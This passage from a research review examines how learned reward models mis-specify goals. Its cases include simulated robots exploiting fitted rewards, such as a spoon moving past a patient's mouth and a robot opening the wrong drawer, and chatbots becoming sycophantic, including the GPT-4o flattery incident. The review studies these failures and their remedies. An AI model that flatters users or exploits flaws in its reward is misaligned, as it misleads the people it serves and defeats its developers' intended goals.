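- M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of these. The best of n normal draws lies about σ√(2·ln n) above the average.

Together, these give

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

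For example, if p is 1 in 1,000, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.6σ, and the bound stops rising once K reaches 6.4 nats. Ten times as many comparisons raise these figures to 4.2σ and 8.7 nats. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with suitably chosen pairs and a suitable base policy, a reward model can achieve this rate up to a constant factor.

The researchers used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which has 70 billion parameters, as the gold model. A chatbot wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 in all. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average true reward that best-of-N reached at any N.

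They repeated this with an approximation to the KL-regularized policy, which reweights the same responses. They also tried noisy labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, and a third of these differed from the noiseless labels. The table shows how much of the variation in peak gain each formula explains (R²) in four of the ten settings.

| Fitted model | Labels | Optimization | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
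|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Noiseless | KL-regularized | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Across all ten settings, the proposed formula had an R² between 0.947 and 0.992. The results clearly favor logarithmic growth over growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √(ln M) over ln M is weaker. A paired test favored √(ln M) for the two larger models with noiseless labels, but it couldn't distinguish the two formulas for the smallest model.

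Either way, returns diminish quickly. A gain exactly proportional to √(ln M) would rise by only 40 percent between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

The experiment increased M by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so it can't distinguish the value of more comparisons from the value of more varied prompts. Finding the best N also required the true reward, which a developer doesn't have. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

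Their law describes the limit set by scarce data. The derivation does not restrict which reward functions the fitted model can express, and the bound keeps growing as M and K grow. The reward model in their proof gives each response its expected true reward given the data. The fitted reward is therefore right on average for any policy that uses those data, and optimizing harder makes the true reward level off instead of fall.

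With a misspecified model, by contrast, the gain approaches a ceiling set by the pseudo-true parameter, which further data cannot raise.

The formula fits well up to 300,000 comparisons even for the smallest model, so the experiment gives no clear sign of such a ceiling. But a ceiling would be hard to see because growth is so slow. Under the same proportional formula, going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons would add only 9 percent.

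Gao and colleagues' results don't separate the two limits either, because a larger model can express more reward functions and may also learn more from the same 90,000 comparisons. A cleaner test would keep the fitted model's size fixed and add comparisons until the gain stopped rising.

### Rewards that favor agreement

When a question has a known answer, researchers can identify sycophancy without a gold model. Shapira and colleagues took prompts from SycophancyEval, a benchmark that adds a user's opinion to questions from factual datasets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. The user tentatively suggests a wrong answer in some prompts, and in others disputes the chatbot's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

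For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user's position and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. They scored the responses with three public reward models: DeBERTa-v3 (0.4 billion parameters), an OpenLLaMA model (3 billion) and Beaver (7 billion). For all three models, the responses instructed to support the user scored higher on average than those instructed to be accurate on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts.

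The covariance theorem implies that weak optimization should increase sycophancy on prompts where the reward favors agreement and reduce it on the rest. The researchers tested this with best-of-N, using responses from a different language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the first group of prompts and fell on the others, as predicted.

This test is easier to pass than it may seem, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the responses. It does show that a gap measured on responses written to specification can carry over to another model's ordinary responses. The result is an average over each group of prompts, so it doesn't show how often the prediction is right for a single prompt.

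A version of the second language model that had been trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the original. But the researchers used an existing public version instead of training their own, so it is weaker evidence about the three reward models they had measured.

The share of 30 to 40 percent is also uncertain. The two instructions could have changed the tone and length of the responses as well as their agreement with the user, and the experiment did not control for this. In at least one prompt, the user asks for the chatbot's favorite color, so there is no mistake to correct.

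### Robot rewards that test well and train badly

In a simulated robot task, the true reward can be a formula that the researchers wrote. Tien and colleagues gave reward models all the relevant information in three such tasks, along with 52,326 comparisons.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success after optimizing the fitted reward | Success after optimizing the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
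| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In each task, the policy trained on the fitted reward scored higher on that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did, so the optimizer worked and the problem was the fitted reward.

The feeding robot's failure resembles the quadratic example. The true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the signed difference in position predicts the true reward about as well as the distance does. The reward model learned to favor a smaller signed difference, so its score kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and moved behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, high speed was slightly correlated with true reward in the data, and the optimized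 robot folded its arm and spun.

Noise in the preferences made the policies worse without lowering test accuracy much. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5 percent led to worse policies than others with 98.5 percent. On the training data, rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than rewards learned from noiseless preferences, but they were further from it in the situations that the optimized policies reached.

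### Predicting which failure will grow

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how a reward model can pass an accuracy test and still amplify a particular failure. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores images of a robot's actions against a written instruction. Before this training, the robot opened the middle drawer 17 percent of the time and the upper drawer 14 percent of the time. In most of its other failures, it made little progress.

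Training against the reward model Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own measure of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Training against a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, also raised both success and wrong-drawer failures.

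A developer who tested Robometer's accuracy might not have noticed the problem. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85 percent of the time. This fell to 54 percent when the failure involved the wrong drawer. The overall figure was still high because the other failures were far more common and easy to recognize.

The initial policy's average scores explain the effect of training. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. By the covariance theorem, weak optimization makes both outcomes more common because both score above the overall average, so a failure can become more common without scoring higher than success.

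Luo and colleagues then tried to predict the result of training on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so when the robot stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the target. The relevant comparison was therefore between the scores for those two outcomes, not between the decoy's score and the overall average.

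The researchers predicted that training would amplify the error in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Decoy stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and fell from 18 percent to zero in the other two.

Across nine studies on the two tasks, the check always predicted the right direction, and the researchers had made seven of the nine predictions before training. The check needs only 120 to 512 attempts by the initial policy, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But someone has to label the failures and know which outcomes can replace one another. They also have to know the possible failures in advance, because the check would miss a new behavior discovered during training.

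In a simpler setup, where the policy chose among fixed sequences of random noise that determined the robot's movements, the researchers also predicted the size of the changes. Predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 across 26 settings. For these predictions, the researchers set the strength of optimization using the reward gain that training had reached. The failure's average score minus the overall average, which can be calculated without knowing that gain, had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured changes across the drawer settings with Robometer. The reward model's initial accuracy at telling successes from wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of only 0.10 with those changes.

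The effect also appeared on a physical robot, with 120 trials for each kind of policy. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3 percent of trials before training, 24.2 percent after training against Robometer, and 10.0 percent after training on task completion.

### How few experiments change the omitted feature

Most of these experiments vary the size of the reward model, the amount of data, the label noise or the strength of optimization, but very few vary which features the reward model omits.

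Tien and colleagues do this directly, from comparisons to a trained policy, in a feeding experiment where they hid the food particles from the reward model. But the experiment covers one task, with one set of hidden inputs and a small network. It also doesn't vary how strongly the hidden feature correlates with the visible ones, so it supports the absorption formula only qualitatively.

Luo and colleagues ran nearly the same test by changing a visible feature that stood in for a missing one. Robometer did not track which drawer the instruction named. It still gave higher scores for opening the middle drawer when they changed the instruction to name the upper one. After each attempt, they therefore returned every object not named in the instruction to its initial position, rendered new images and scored those.

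Opening the wrong drawer then looked like making no progress, and the average score for doing so fell from 0.61 to 0.19. Training on this reward raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. When the researchers rendered the images again without resetting the objects, training still amplified the failures, so the improvement came from hiding the wrong drawer's movement.

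*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) also manipulates reward features in a simulated control problem, though it infers the reward from an agent's behavior rather than from comparisons. Fixing three weights at 1, when their true values were 8, 3 and 8, barely worsened the final result. The data contained the least information about these three features, and the algorithm already suppressed them.

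*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) offers a suitable starting point for experiments on text. It defines the true reward by two known qualities of a response, truthfulness and instruction-following, and trains reward models on fixed text embeddings. An experiment could test the theory directly in a language model by removing the information about truthfulness from those embeddings, fitting a reward model, and optimizing a policy against it, but none of the language-model experiments described here does this.

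## Audits of trained reward models and a deployed failure

When a reward model learns from people's preferences, nobody has a formula for the true reward to check it against. Researchers can still test it by changing one feature of a response at a time and comparing which version the reward model scores higher with which version people choose.

### How a counterfactual audit works

Simply comparing the average scores of responses with and without the feature mixes the feature's effect with that of everything that accompanies it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which negative responses also contain more typos. A reward model that penalizes typos and ignores sentiment would then appear to reward positive sentiment.

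Asking a language model to rewrite each response doesn't fully solve the problem, because rewriting changes other things too. GPT-4o, for instance, nearly always fixes typos, whatever edit it is asked to make. Suppose a positive tone adds 0.1 to the score and fixing the typos adds 0.3. If GPT-4o rewrites a positive response to be negative and also fixes its typos, the score rises by 0.2, so it looks as if the reward model penalizes a positive tone.

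RATE therefore rewrites the response a second time, back to positive, and compares the two rewrites. Neither has typos, so the difference is the correct 0.1. Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right average effect if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to that of the target feature.

This kind of audit estimates how much weight the fitted reward puts on a feature. Determining whether that weight is wrong requires human judgments of the same pairs.

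### Five features compared with people's choices

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this method on four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. They tested five features, with 100 questions for each: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. Three people judged each pair, and the study used the majority judgment.

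| Feature added | Reward models prefer it | People prefer it | Agreement among judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | 80.7% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 71.9% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 77.3% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | 85.7% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | 74.1% |

The models chose the structured version 89.5 percent of the time, about as often as people. But they favored length, jargon and vagueness much more than people did. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs.

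That last figure is hard to interpret because the judges often disagreed. The agreement measure counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so three people choosing by coin flip would average 75 percent. The judges did no better than this on length and sycophancy. For those features, how often people prefer the edited version overall is more informative than which version won in a particular pair.

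The vagueness result has a different weakness, because the reward models may have been responding to headings. They strongly favor structure, and in the paper's printed example the vague answer is a series of short points with headings, while the specific one is ordinary prose. Rewriting twice can't cancel this error, because one rewrite adds the headings and the other removes them.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4 percent of the time. Length, sycophancy and vagueness had about the same correlation with people's choices in the training data as in the edited pairs.

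These figures suggest different causes for different features. People preferred structure in both the training data and the edited pairs, so the reward models probably learned a real preference. Jargon looks more like a proxy for an omitted feature. People chose it slightly more than half the time in ordinary data, where it may accompany expertise, but only a fifth of the time in the edited pairs, where little else changed. Neither explanation works well for length. People disliked added length in the edited pairs, and the training sample shows no clear preference for it that the models could have learned.

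Newer reward models can have the opposite length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, which have known answers and so don't need human judges. They measured how often each model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one, first with correct answers averaging 171 words and then with the same answers padded to 477. Padding made an older model more likely to prefer the correct answer. It made several newer models less likely to do so, and they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for length. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the data, and a stable human taste for long answers can't be its only cause.

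All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer began with that phrase, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. Absorption is a plausible cause, since hedged answers are probably wrong more often in ordinary data. But without human judgments of these pairs, we can't rule out that raters prefer confident answers.

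### Do raters prefer agreement?

Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy by adding a suggested answer to the user's question. They kept only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored agreement higher than disagreement 24 to 63 percent of the time. When the suggestion was right, they did so 60 to almost 100 percent of the time. The researchers tried to remove the preference for agreement from the models' internal features, but they couldn't reduce harmful agreement without reducing helpful agreement or causing other problems.

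This is what one would expect if agreement stands in for correctness that the reward model can't fully check, since users are often right.

Other evidence suggests that raters like agreement for its own sake. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that earlier research found matching the user's beliefs to be among the most predictive features of human preference. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three preference datasets by separating appropriate from inappropriate agreement. A language model graded how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim was valid. The gaps below are the share of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

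| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF, raters favored agreement much more when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. A reward model that can't tell these cases apart would still learn to reward agreement in both. In Chatbot Arena, people often chose the agreeable response to an invalid moral or personal claim, which is better evidence that they wanted agreement. This evidence isn't conclusive because the two responses usually came from different language models and differed in other ways.

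The datasets also differ in who the raters were and how they were asked to judge. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers in their own conversations, HH-RLHF's paid crowdworkers judged as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment's raters were recruited in five countries for a study of differences in values. If a developer pools such data without recording the source, the rater's role becomes hidden context. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train reward models on these datasets, so their results don't show how much of each gap a reward model would learn.

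A reward model can learn to reward sycophancy even when a language model replaces the human raters. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model with a separate weight for each behavior on a list. The language model Gemma provided the training preferences, following a written constitution that discourages sycophancy. The fitted weight on sycophancy was still positive. Gemma may have favored sycophantic responses despite the constitution, or sycophancy may have correlated with a preferred quality missing from the list.

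### Values inherited from the starting network

Developers usually build a reward model by training a pretrained language model on preference data, and both influence the result. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the choice of pretrained model affects the values the reward model favors.

Researchers compared ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", including negative versions about the worst thing ever. They then compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", and with communion, such as "friends".

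Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions. The differences had a Cohen's d (the gap between averages, in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43, conventionally a small to medium effect. The difference was more visible among the ten highest-scoring answers, which on average included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

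The same pattern appeared in the word probabilities of the original language models, before any reward training. To test whether the original model caused it, the researchers trained their own reward models from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 3-billion-parameter Llama, using identical data and settings. On about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through and never closed.

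More data reduced the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma. When the researchers trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, the difference had largely disappeared by about 100,000. But reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two public reward models built on Gemma and Llama also retained a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve the original network's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values too.

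One likely reason for this influence is that training changes a weight slowly when the compared responses differ little in the corresponding feature. In the straight-line approximation with uncorrelated features, gradient descent closes the gap between a weight and its best-fitting value at a rate proportional to the feature's variance within pairs. Suppose this variance is 1 for accuracy and 0.01 for a preference for freedom over love. When training has closed 99 percent of the gap for accuracy, it has closed only 4.5 percent for the other feature.

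Many reward functions can therefore fit the comparisons about equally well but rank other responses differently, and the starting network helps determine which one training finds. Adding comparisons that involve the feature can correct this error, which is not true of misspecification in the strict sense.

The study doesn't compare either family with people's answers, so it can't establish which is closer to human values or whether both are wrong. One-word answers are also very different from ordinary chatbot responses. The paper reports similar patterns in searches for high-scoring longer answers, but this evidence is preliminary.

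### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on April 29 and attributed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses to too much focus on short-term feedback. A more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2 and explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes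 that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

Individually harmless changes can combine in this way because their effects add. Suppose the total reward puts a weight of −0.15 on flattery, and each of two changes adds 0.1. Either change alone brings the weight to −0.05, so optimization still reduces flattery if nothing else correlates with it. Both changes together bring the weight to +0.05, and optimization increases flattery.

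OpenAI's offline tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good. The small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

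The user trial was a weak check on the new reward signal because both drew on user ratings. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such trials. If users rate flattery highly in the moment, a model that learns to flatter from those ratings will also do well in a trial that relies on them.

The incident most directly supports the explanation that raters really prefer agreeable answers, since users approved of the more agreeable model. But the company's complaint about short-term feedback also fits the explanation that the reward model omitted a feature. If the true reward is what users would endorse after some time, immediate approval is an imperfect substitute for it, and flattery raises approval without raising the true reward. Hidden context may also have contributed, because a rating doesn't record the user's state or what happened after the conversation.

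OpenAI published no data that would distinguish between these explanations, and it did not report retraining the model without the new signal. It described its account as an early assessment. Part of the sycophancy may have come from earlier stages of training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) finds that sycophancy is already present before post-training in most of the model families it measured, and that later stages can raise or lower it.

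*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, arguing that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

### Tracing a behavior to a named reward

A year later, OpenAI traced a more trivial behavior to a particular reward signal. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 percent more often, and later models used it more often still. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) connects the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its uses of the word, so "goblin" was about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as in other responses.

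OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the responses with these words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined. By the covariance theorem, a positive relationship like this between a behavior and the reward makes the behavior more common under weak optimization.

This is stronger evidence than the company gave for GPT-4o, but it still comes from comparing naturally occurring responses. Those that mention goblins may be more playful in other ways too, so the reward could have favored either playfulness in general or the creatures themselves. Either preference would make goblins more common. OpenAI could have distinguished the two by replacing the word in otherwise identical responses and scoring them again.

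The habit also spread beyond the condition that OpenAI had rewarded. During training, mentions rose in nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. GPT-5.5 overused the words even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI found many examples of them in the model's fine-tuning data. A behavior can reach a new model through text that earlier models wrote, so an audit of only the new model's reward signals could miss the cause.

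Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed the reward itself. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favor sycophancy. For each value, they had a language model write one set of grading instructions that emphasized it and another that favored its opposite. Their request to the model didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

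They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against each set of instructions. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test cases when the instructions emphasized the value, 36.9 percent when they favored the opposite, and 37.9 percent when they were neutral. Emphasizing the value produced more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values. For 20 randomly chosen values, it increased inappropriate agreement for some and reduced it for others. Because only the grading instructions changed, this is good evidence that a reward for a desirable quality can also increase sycophancy, though the effect was modest and the researchers had chosen the original values to make it visible.

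### Why audits rarely identify the cause

Very different preferences can give a reward model the same bias. In the table below, three groups of raters each produce a fitted weight of about +0.3 on flattery. The first group dislikes flattery, but flattery accompanies accuracy in the training data, and the reward model can't detect accuracy. Everyone in the second group likes flattery a little. The third group is divided over flattery, and the reward model isn't given the rater's identity.

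| Raters' true weight on flattery | Fitted weight | People choosing the flattering version of an edited pair | Same person choosing the same way on two such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 for everyone | +0.3 | 45% | 50% |
| +0.3 for everyone | +0.3 | 57% | 51% |
| +1.5 for half, −0.7 for half | +0.3 | 57% | 63% |

An audit of the reward model alone can't distinguish the three rows. Human judgments of edited pairs separate the first row from the others, but only if the judges resemble the people who supplied the training data. Otherwise, a difference in taste between the two groups looks like an absorbed feature. The jargon result may have this problem, because the online participants who judged the edited pairs may have valued technical language less than the original raters did.

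Researchers need several judgments from each person to separate the second row from the third. Bharadwaj and colleagues allowed each participant at most three judgments per feature and kept only the majority vote on each pair, which removes most of the relevant information.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that preference datasets don't reliably identify raters and usually don't record workload, breaks or what raters saw earlier. They suggest that prolonged stress could shift the judgments of many raters in the same direction, so that collecting more labels wouldn't average the shift away. They propose a test of this hypothesis but don't yet have evidence for it.

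A bias inherited from the starting network could also produce a weight of +0.3 on flattery, even if raters were indifferent to it. Comparing the weight with human judgments would show that it was wrong but not where it came from. The most direct way to check the source is to train reward models from different starting networks on the same data, as Christian and colleagues did, but audits of finished reward models seldom include this step.

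Most audits also start from a list of suspected features. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead searches for candidate biases and tests them with edited responses. This can reveal biases nobody suspected, but the edits still measure what the reward model favors, not why it came to favor it.

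## Remedies and what they leave in place

A developer who finds an unwanted weight in a reward model can subtract its contribution from the score, penalize the behavior it encourages, refit the model on a different mix of comparisons, or combine several reward models. All four remedies change what the policy optimizes, but none adds a feature that the reward model omitted.

### Subtracting one feature

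The earlier reward model, whose only input was length, gave length a weight of +0.3 even though raters disliked length, because longer answers in the comparisons were more accurate. The obvious correction, subtracting 0.3 for each unit of length, gives every answer the same score, so optimization does nothing. If length and accuracy are uncorrelated in the base policy, the correction prevents a loss in true reward of 0.06s. If their correlation there is 0.5, it prevents a gain of 0.09s. The comparisons and the reward model are identical in both cases, so the developer cannot tell which case applies by testing them.

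*Reward Bias Substitution* develops this problem into a general theory. A developer chooses a list of features and an audit distribution, meaning the prompts and responses used to test the reward model. Least squares then gives the weighted sum of features that best approximates the reward on that distribution. If g is the weight on the unwanted feature, the corrected reward is

r(y) − g · feature(y).

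On the audit distribution, the weight on the unwanted feature is now exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged, so an audit of that feature is guaranteed to pass.

The outcome depends on two policies, one optimized against the original reward and the other against the corrected reward at the same s. The paper classifies the outcome by what happens to the true reward and to the other spurious features, features that don't affect the true reward when the rest are held fixed.

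| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

A separate label, audit-distribution sensitivity, applies to corrections whose outcome changes when the developer estimates g on different data, such as a language model's judgments instead of people's.

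The paper's main theorem is that no score computed on the audit distribution can distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the true reward of every audited response. The proof uses a fitted reward that is the sum of three normally distributed features, here called length, confidence and accuracy. The true reward depends only on accuracy, and the three features are uncorrelated in the audit data. The developer removes length from the fitted reward. By the covariance theorem, this changes the average of any other feature by −s times its covariance with length under the base policy. The table shows four base policies at s = 1, with every feature scaled to a variance of 1.

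| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit data, the reward model and the correction are the same in every row, so the audit scores are too. The theorem depends on the audit data coming from somewhere other than the base policy. A developer who audits the base policy's responses and knows s can weight each response by exp(s·r) to estimate what either policy would do. That estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized policy concentrates on responses that the sample rarely includes.

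The definition of "substitution" counts any change in how much the policy exploits another feature, including a decrease, such as the fall in confidence in the third row. For confidence to rise, something else must be true. Rewarding length may have been holding confidence down, as it would if longer answers hedge more, or the developer may use the freed KL divergence to optimize harder. With three uncorrelated features of equal weight, the optimized policy is 1.5s² nats from the base policy, and removing one feature reduces this to s². A developer who keeps to the original KL budget can then raise s by 22 percent, which raises confidence by the same proportion.

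Refitting the reward model without length makes the weights on other features substitute for it. In the earlier example, the fitted weights on length and citations were +0.15 and +0.49, respectively. Subtracting the length term leaves the weight on citations at 0.49, but refitting without length raises it to 0.54 because length is then an omitted feature.

The paper also proves that an evaluator can identify the outcome by measuring the true reward and every listed spurious feature under both optimized policies. This nearly restates the definitions, but it supports a practical recommendation that developers run best-of-N or a short training run from at least two different base policies, and report the changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with the change in quality. If quality falls, the developer should try subtracting only part of the weight. If some fraction improves quality,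 the full correction overshot. If no fraction helps, the feature probably carried real information. Even a thorough evaluation can rule out substitution only among the listed features, and it needs a measure of the true reward that doesn't share the reward model's errors.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

The researchers tested substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot, against the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt. They subtracted a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each response's score. They ran each penalty with four random seeds, and each of the twelve runs took 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts with β = 0.02. Afterward, they asked the trained models questions from TriviaQA and had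 them state their confidence in each answer.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

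Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. The size of the damage is uncertain because the 95 percent interval for the lowest TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29 to 52 percent.

The researchers classify the result as a harmful substitution of confidence for length. They reason that reward models favor confident answers and that a length penalty discourages hedging. But the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from lower accuracy. Stating more confidence doesn't make an answer wrong, so the accuracy loss needs another explanation. Overcorrection with a small side effect on confidence would produce similar results. The researchers did not measure whether the reward model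 favored the more confident responses from the trained policies, or whether those policies refused more often.

A length penalty might also increase sycophancy. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalty did not significantly change how often policies abandoned an answer under pushback.

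The paper also surveys 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. None reports enough to establish successful mitigation by the paper's standard:

- Five show the true reward falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the researchers' own re-tests.
- Twelve report a better policy but do not measure the relevant side effects.
- Thirteen do not isolate or measure the correction's effect on the true reward.

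The standard is strict, so a method that improves quality while slightly changing some other feature may fail it and still be worth using. It is more worrying that none of the 30 measured the policy's expressed confidence, although many targeted length.

### Removing a direction inside the network

Fein and colleagues correct the reward model's internal features instead of its final score. To find the direction that represents length, they feed the model concise and verbose versions of correct answers, average the final-layer features of each group, and take the difference. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a vector p. For a response with features h, they replace h with

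h − (p·h)·p,

which removes everything the features contain along that direction. The reward model's final layer then computes the score as usual. The method needs only a small labeled dataset and no retraining.

The correction reduced biases involving length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer, without significantly lowering accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Afterward, all five reward models scored direct answers higher than hedged ones on questions where they ranked the correct answer first, and scored hedged answers higher on questions where they didn't.

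The method depends on p representing the unwanted feature and little else. Suppose the final layer gives accuracy a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.3, but the verbose examples are also somewhat more accurate, so p has a component of 0.6 along accuracy and 0.8 along length. Removing p lowers the weight on accuracy to 0.50 and changes the weight on length to −0.37, so the reward model penalizes length when the developer wanted it to be neutral.

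Sycophancy resisted the correction, as did what Fein and colleagues call model-style sensitivity, a reward model's tendency to favor or penalize responses that resemble a particular language model's writing. They suggest that such features are entangled with quality and with one another. A correction for sycophancy would also have to depend on whether the user is right, and a single direction for agreement can't capture that.

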